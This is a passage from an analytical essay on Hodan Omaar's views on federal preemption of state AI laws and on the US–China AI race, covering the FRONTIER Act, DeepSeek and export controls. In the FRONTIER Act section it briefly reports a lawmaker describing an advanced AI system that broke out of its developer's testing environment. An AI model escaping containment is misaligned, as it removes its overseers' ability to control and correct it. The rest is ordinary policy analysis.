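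The moratorium would probably have spared the Utah sandbox that Omaar later praised. Frazier and Thierer describe an exception for laws whose "primary purpose and effect" is to remove legal obstacles to AI or make it easier to use, and Utah's waiver of prescribing rules for Doctronic does that. The conditions Utah attached are less certain to have survived, because requiring malpractice insurance for an AI system's decisions looks like a special rule for AI. Utah's separate duty to tell consumers when they are dealing with AI would have been at real risk unless it counted as a general rule. The Senate's version also had no exception for criminal law, so according to the Center for American Progress it could have blocked a Utah statute on AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

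### What defenders of state laws reply

Defenders of state laws say states are usually the first to protect people from new harms. The GW Regulatory Studies Center notes that local officials hear complaints when a school or an employer misuses AI. Tennessee protected musicians from AI voice cloning in 2024, when Congress had done nothing comparable. The Center for American Progress adds that technology companies helped create the patchwork of state laws by opposing federal privacy bills that would have replaced many state rules.

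These are good arguments against the moratorium but weaker ones against Omaar's position on SB 53. Hiring and schooling happen in particular places, and states have long written the laws that govern them, whereas a frontier model is the same product in Tennessee and California.

On frontier models, a better reply to Omaar is that state rules are converging. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared six state bills with European and industry rules and found a common core in which developers assess risks, take steps to reduce them, and write and publish a safety framework. The most demanding state proposals failed, and the ones that became law were closer to what companies already did. None of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan contains SB 1047's shutdown requirement. CSIS concludes that Congress should treat the states as test beds for a federal law. Omaar would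 answer that similar laws still require separate filings. That is true, but separate filings are a smaller problem than the "conflicting obligations" she warned about in October.

### What has happened since

President Trump tried to get around Congress by signing an executive order on December 11, 2025, that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal rules implicitly override laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center disputes the legal authority for both actions.

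An executive order can threaten states, but their laws remain in force until Congress or a court displaces them. Omaar wrote in October 2025 that lasting preemption would have to go through Congress's ordinary process with Democratic votes. She has been right so far, and Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, agrees that a bipartisan deal is needed.

Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, found that states kept passing AI bills, but narrower ones than before, on subjects such as chatbots for children and AI at work. In May, Colorado replaced its broad 2024 law with a lighter one based on notices to consumers, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. This is another sign that states can revise their judgments, although Colorado did so under federal pressure.

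Illinois gives the clearest support to Omaar's prediction that states would pass similar but not identical laws. Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and blamed Congress and the president for failing to pass something similar. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the same core template as in California and New York, with some additions. The main addition is a yearly outside audit, which New York had just dropped. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, with audits a year later. Illinois also barred its own cities and counties from regulating AI, which applies Omaar's argument about states to local governments.

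Lawyers disagree about how to describe these statutes collectively. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, see an "emerging patchwork," while Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls them "essentially a national framework." Both descriptions are fair, because an audit is a much bigger addition than an ownership form, but a company that commissions one for Illinois breaks no rule in California or New York.

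Her prediction about Congress has been less accurate. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft borrowed heavily from the state laws it would probably have displaced. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes one critic, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, as saying that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling."

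Three Republicans and three Democrats then introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), large developers would have to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and undergo annual audits. The largest of them would also have to hire federally licensed verifiers to judge whether their safeguards were adequate. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In return, states could not impose new obligations on developers in the same areas, a clause aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law.

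The FRONTIER Act is close to the national framework Omaar asked for and considerably stricter than SB 53. Three Republicans sponsor it, which would be unlikely if California's law had driven Republicans away from such rules. They may have been reacting to AI itself more than to any state. Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) quotes one of them, Erin Houchin, on an advanced system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week. But three sponsors don't show that the party as a whole supports such rules. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported in June that the White House was skeptical of strict requirements on companies, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows no action on the bill after its referral to two House committees.

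The terms are now moving away from what she wanted. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and on November 19 Trahan called for "floor preemption," under which state laws more protective than the federal one would stand. Broadband Breakfast points out that somebody would have to decide which laws qualify. Companies could end up with a federal law and a patchwork of state laws on top of it. This lends some support to Omaar's warning that state laws complicate a deal, but she expected Republicans to object to California's law, whereas Democrats now have state laws of their own to protect. The election may explain the change just as well.

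## How did she compare China and the United States in AI, and has the comparison held up?

Omaar predicted in August 2024 that China would catch up with the United States in AI, and she doubted that export controls could prevent it. As of late 2026, the strongest models are still American, and the best Chinese ones are some months behind. Her forecast looks better for open models, because Chinese companies now make the best ones. Competition with China is one of her reasons for wanting federal law to override state AI laws.

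### The 2024 report

In *How Innovative Is China in AI?*, Omaar (2024) wrote that it was "only a matter of time" before China caught up with or overtook the United States. ITIF published the report in a series on Chinese innovation, with funding from the Smith Richardson Foundation. Omaar studied two Chinese startups, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI, and collected published data on research, patents, talent and infrastructure. She also drew on interviews and a roundtable with experts on the Chinese industry, who could speak anonymously. Anonymity probably made them franker, but readers can't tell how many held each view.

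Her main figures mostly favored the United States.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2014–2024 | $605 billion | $86 billion |
| Notable machine learning models, 2023 | 61 | 15 |
| Generative AI papers, as of 2023 | 12,030 | 12,450 |
| Places among the ten most-cited institutions in generative AI | 5 | 1 |
| Share of AI patents that inventors also filed abroad | 32% | 4% |
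| Share of the top 2% of AI researchers by origin, 2022 | 28% | 26% |

Chinese organizations filed about four times as many AI patents as American organizations did in 2022. But few Chinese inventors filed abroad. Filing abroad costs money, so inventors who do it probably expect their patents to be valuable.

Omaar based her forecast more on how fast some of these levels were changing than on the levels themselves. Her figures on researchers came from MacroPolo, a think tank that counted people with papers at NeurIPS, a selective AI conference. China's share of the top 2 percent of researchers rose from 10 percent in 2019 to 26 percent in 2022, while the American share fell from 35 to 28 percent. More of the top Chinese researchers still ended up in the United States than anywhere else, but a growing number were staying in China.

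She also had good evidence that the Chinese state helps companies with data as well as money. Economists who examined nearly 1,900 government contracts for facial recognition found that companies with access to high-quality government data later produced significantly more commercial AI software. It is less clear that this helps with language models, which learn mostly from text.

### Two readings on a Chinese-language test

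To show that Chinese models were closing the gap, Omaar relied heavily on SuperCLUE, a Chinese-language test of skills such as reasoning, calculation and coding. In April 2024 the best American model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, scored 79, and the best Chinese model, Baichuan3, scored 73. In June OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 81 and Alibaba's Qwen2-72B scored 77. The gap had fallen from 6 points to 4 in two months. At that rate, China would have drawn level by October 2024.

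The test seems to have changed between the two editions. GPT-4 and another version of GPT-4 Turbo appear in both lists, and each lost 2 points, as much as the gap narrowed. Google's small Gemma-7B lost 6 points, while the Chinese model Baichuan2-13B lost none. Unchanged models don't normally get worse, so the June questions were probably harder, and harder for some models than for others. That could easily change the gap by 2 points.

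A test in Chinese is also little guide to how the same models compare in English. The table does show fairly well how many Chinese companies had become competitive in Chinese. American models took the first four places in April, but five of the top seven in June were Chinese, each from a different company. One of the five was DeepSeek, which became famous seven months later.

### Where the report overreaches

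Omaar's figures for private and state investment are inconsistent. Her count of 1,944 Chinese AI companies comes from a commercial database, but she also cites research in which Chinese government venture funds invested $184 billion in 9,623 AI companies, about five times as many as the database lists for the whole country. The researchers covered a longer period and used a broader definition, which included robotics, automation and big data.

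Omaar gives both definitions and warns that counts of AI firms vary between studies. But she writes that the state is trying to fill the gap in private funding, and her figures don't show how much of it the state has filled. Adding the state and private sums isn't really valid under these definitions, but even then the total would be less than half the American figure.

She also made a stronger claim for China in the press release than in the report. ITIF quoted her in the release as saying that China was producing "cutting-edge models that exceed those of its global peers." In the report, she wrote that American models "currently outperform" Chinese ones, although she said some Chinese models were superior.

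The forecast has no date, so it is hard to prove wrong. A reader in 2024 couldn't have known from the forecast whether to expect China to catch up in one year or fifteen.

### Export controls and the alternative

Omaar argued that export controls had achieved little and pushed China to develop its own technology. Chinese companies had stockpiled chips, bought them from resellers and rented American ones through cloud services. Huawei was selling "AI-in-a-box" products, which combine its chips with trained models so that a business can run AI on site without Nvidia's best hardware.

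These are two separate arguments, and they point toward different policies. If Chinese companies can still get American chips, the US government could close the gaps in the controls. If the controls are creating a Chinese chip industry, closing the gaps might speed that up, since a company that can rent Nvidia chips abroad has less reason to buy Huawei's.

Her chapter on computing power is more cautious than her introduction. In it, she reports that some experts believed the controls were hurting Chinese AI in the short term, though others disagreed. Of 20 Chinese language models in one study, developers had built 17 with Nvidia chips and only 3 with Chinese ones. Huawei's best alternative was less efficient than Nvidia's A100, and experts doubted that China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, could compete commercially using its older equipment.

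Her eight recommendations are mostly about the United States. Four concern developing AI. She wanted Congress to double the tax credit for research, release federal research money faster and more flexibly, and make more data available for training. She also warned against overly strict export controls and unwarranted antitrust cases. The other four concern adoption. She asked for a national plan covering sectors such as healthcare and education, faster use of AI by federal agencies, investment in digital infrastructure, and a tax credit covering at least half of what companies spend on AI training for workers. The merits of most of these recommendations don't depend on how close China is to the United States in AI.

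### DeepSeek

On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems in steps before answering. Much of the excitement was about cost. Stanford FSI's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* gives the calculation for V3, the model R1 was built on. DeepSeek used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for 2.788 million chip-hours, or about eight weeks. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million.

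The release seemed to vindicate Omaar, who had listed DeepSeek among China's leading developers the previous summer. In *DeepSeek Is a Reality Check Washington Can’t Afford to Get Wrong*, Omaar (2025) told policymakers not to treat the company as an anomaly, since China had more than 250 generative AI startups. She also called China's success "politically engineered" and argued that American antitrust policy kept companies from forming the partnerships that helped Chinese companies grow.

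Her evidence for the political claim is thin. She points out that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, attended a symposium with Premier Li Qiang on the day R1 came out. This suggests the government wanted to support DeepSeek once it had succeeded, not that it engineered the success. The money and expertise came from its parent company, High-Flyer, a trading firm that had long used AI. Her evidence on antitrust includes a deal with ByteDance that she admits was an unconfirmed rumor.

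She also repeated the popular but misleading comparison between DeepSeek's costs and OpenAI's. Gregory Allen, who runs an AI center at the think tank CSIS, explained the problem in *DeepSeek*, his April 2025 testimony to a House subcommittee. He noted that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure covered only the final training run and left out hundreds of earlier experiments. He also cited an estimate by the consulting firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek and its parent had spent $1.63 billion on servers for AI chips.

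### Did DeepSeek show that export controls had failed?

Omaar didn't mention export controls in her DeepSeek essay, but other analysts argued mostly about them. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) is closest to her earlier view. It argues that scarce chips forced Chinese engineers to find efficient methods that Americans with plenty of chips had no reason to look for, and that China will have both the methods and the chips once it makes its own advanced chips.

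The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that a developer who gets more from each chip gains more from having additional chips, just as oil reserves would have become more valuable if Henry Ford had found a way to drive ten times as far on the same gasoline. Liang had said that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem," not money. The think tank wanted to add Nvidia's H20 chip to the controls and stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips remotely.

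The first controls, in October 2022, limited both a chip's processing power and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded by slowing the connections on its best chips and selling them to China as the A800 and H800. According to Allen, officials realized by December 2022 that this would defeat the policy, but they did not block the sales until October 2023. Nvidia sold more than $9 billion of products to China during roughly that year. DeepSeek trained its model on chips that the government had left legal for a year, so its success is poor evidence of what tighter controls would have done.

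Allen's testimony also supports part of Omaar's argument. He thought China's progress in making its own chips was a bigger threat than DeepSeek. SMIC had obtained American equipment that other Chinese factories had stockpiled, and expected to be able to process 50,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025. But SMIC had been making chips of that generation since July 2021, more than a year before the Biden administration first restricted chipmaking equipment, so those restrictions can't have started China's push for self-reliance, although they may well have sped it up.

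The two sides disagree less about whether export controls can delay China than about how much a delay matters. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* concludes that controls can "at best slow and disrupt" China's effort to build an alternative to Nvidia and its manufacturer, TSMC. Omaar had written that holding China back wouldn't work "in the long run," which is compatible with a delay of several years. The Foundation for American Innovation expected AI to pass human abilities around 2025 to 2027, and on that view even a year's delay could be decisive. Omaar was thinking about industries that compete over decades, where a year matters much less.

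### Exporting American AI

In the second half of 2025, Omaar turned to how the United States could persuade other countries to build on its technology. President Trump's AI Action Plan had promised them "full-stack" packages of American hardware, software and models. In *The Hard Part Won't Be Exporting US AI*, Omaar (2025) liked the ambition but thought the offer was too standardized.

She explained that China often has an easier time with foreign projects because its state banks lend a government the money for a whole project, and Chinese companies then get the contracts. American agencies mostly offer guarantees, insurance or part of the financing, so the company still carries much of the risk. At Konza Technopolis, a planned smart city in Kenya, China provided loans and Huawei built a data center, installed traffic and public safety systems, and trained local workers.

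The United States can't afford to match this everywhere, so Omaar advised it to pick countries with strong digital foundations but little capital or computing power, such as Kenya and Nigeria. She said it should tailor projects to their needs and stop presenting itself as the democratic choice, because cuts to foreign aid had used up its goodwill. She also recommended binding agreements to guarantee access, since governments feared that a political dispute could cut them off overnight.

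A few weeks later, in *AI Sovereignty Makes Everyone Weaker*, Omaar (2025) attacked one government response to that fear, "AI sovereignty." The term can mean building one's own AI to avoid depending on foreigners, or controlling the terms on which foreign AI operates. She considers both protectionist. Her example is Britain, which welcomes American suppliers but planned to favor computing infrastructure on British soil. She objects that a server's location doesn't make it secure, and that keeping everything in one country can make supplies less reliable. To her credit, she also blames American tariffs for making sovereignty look like self-defense.

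Her objection is convincing about data security but doesn't address the fear of being cut off, which she had taken seriously in August. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes sovereignty as a source of resilience and possibly a deterrent, because a country that controls something others need is harder to cut off. Omaar would rely on binding agreements, but she doesn't explain who could enforce one against the United States. The problem may already be real. According to consensusdrift's newsletter article *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on June 12, 2026, to suspend foreigners' access to its two most capable models. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

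Omaar formally set out her proposals in December 2025, in the Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to International Trade Administration Regarding the American AI Exports Program* (2025). She wanted the program to open difficult markets and stay out of deals that companies were already making themselves. She also argued that officials shouldn't simply pick countries that appear on both a commercial and a strategic list, because one country that offers modest gains of both kinds may be worth less than two countries that each offer a large gain of one kind.

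Partners would have to promise not to exclude American companies or favor their own, which is a lot to ask when the program exists to promote American companies. The requirement also puts her at odds with the administration, which was offering countries "sovereign AI capabilities with American technology," according to Lawfare.

### The gap in late 2026

American companies still make the best models. In November, Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, 2026). The leading American labs also have stronger models they haven't released, so comparing public models probably understates their lead.

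The gap hasn't clearly narrowed since DeepSeek's release either. Allen judged that DeepSeek's January 2025 models were about as good as the best American models of the previous summer, which put China roughly half a year behind. China is still some months behind. Keeping pace with such a fast-moving frontier is impressive, but Omaar predicted that Chinese developers would catch up.

Computing power helps explain why they haven't. CFR's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad* puts about 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance in the United States and 15 percent in China, though it warns that the Chinese figure is probably too low.

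Omaar's assessment of open models has held up much better. She noted in 2024 that China's open-source models were gaining ground and that some already beat Google's and Meta's. By June 2026, Hale (2026) was reporting in *Many US tech firms are turning to China's DeepSeek* that American companies were switching to Chinese models because of the cost of American ones. The Record (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, described a November report by two Republican committee chairs that named Airbnb and DoorDash among the users. The chairs called the trend a security risk and wanted to bar the models from federal contract work. In August, Spitzer (2026) had found in *Chinese AI models at the centre of growing divide in Silicon Valley* that the technology industry was split over whether the government should restrict access to the models.

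These companies are choosing Chinese models for reasons other than top capability. Many business tasks don't need the best model, and a cheap one that a company can modify and run itself may be more useful. A country can therefore be behind on the most advanced models and still win many customers, which is easy to miss when asking only who is ahead, as Omaar does.

Moonshot, one of the two startups she studied in 2024, is a good test of her views on export controls. She admired its chatbot, Kimi, for handling very long texts. The Rundown AI (2026) found in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Amazon's new open model on two coding tests. But Moonshot has depended on renting Nvidia chips in data centers outside China, the kind of workaround Omaar had described. Since November 19, 2026, the United States has required licenses for advanced chips in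 data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

The Business Times (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026) reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses that access entirely. The sources are unnamed, and a company in Moonshot's position has some reason to exaggerate the harm. Still, if the estimate is even roughly right, the earlier controls had limited success partly because they left this route open. Omaar would predict that Moonshot will turn to Chinese chips and come back stronger, but the rule is too new to tell whether that will happen.
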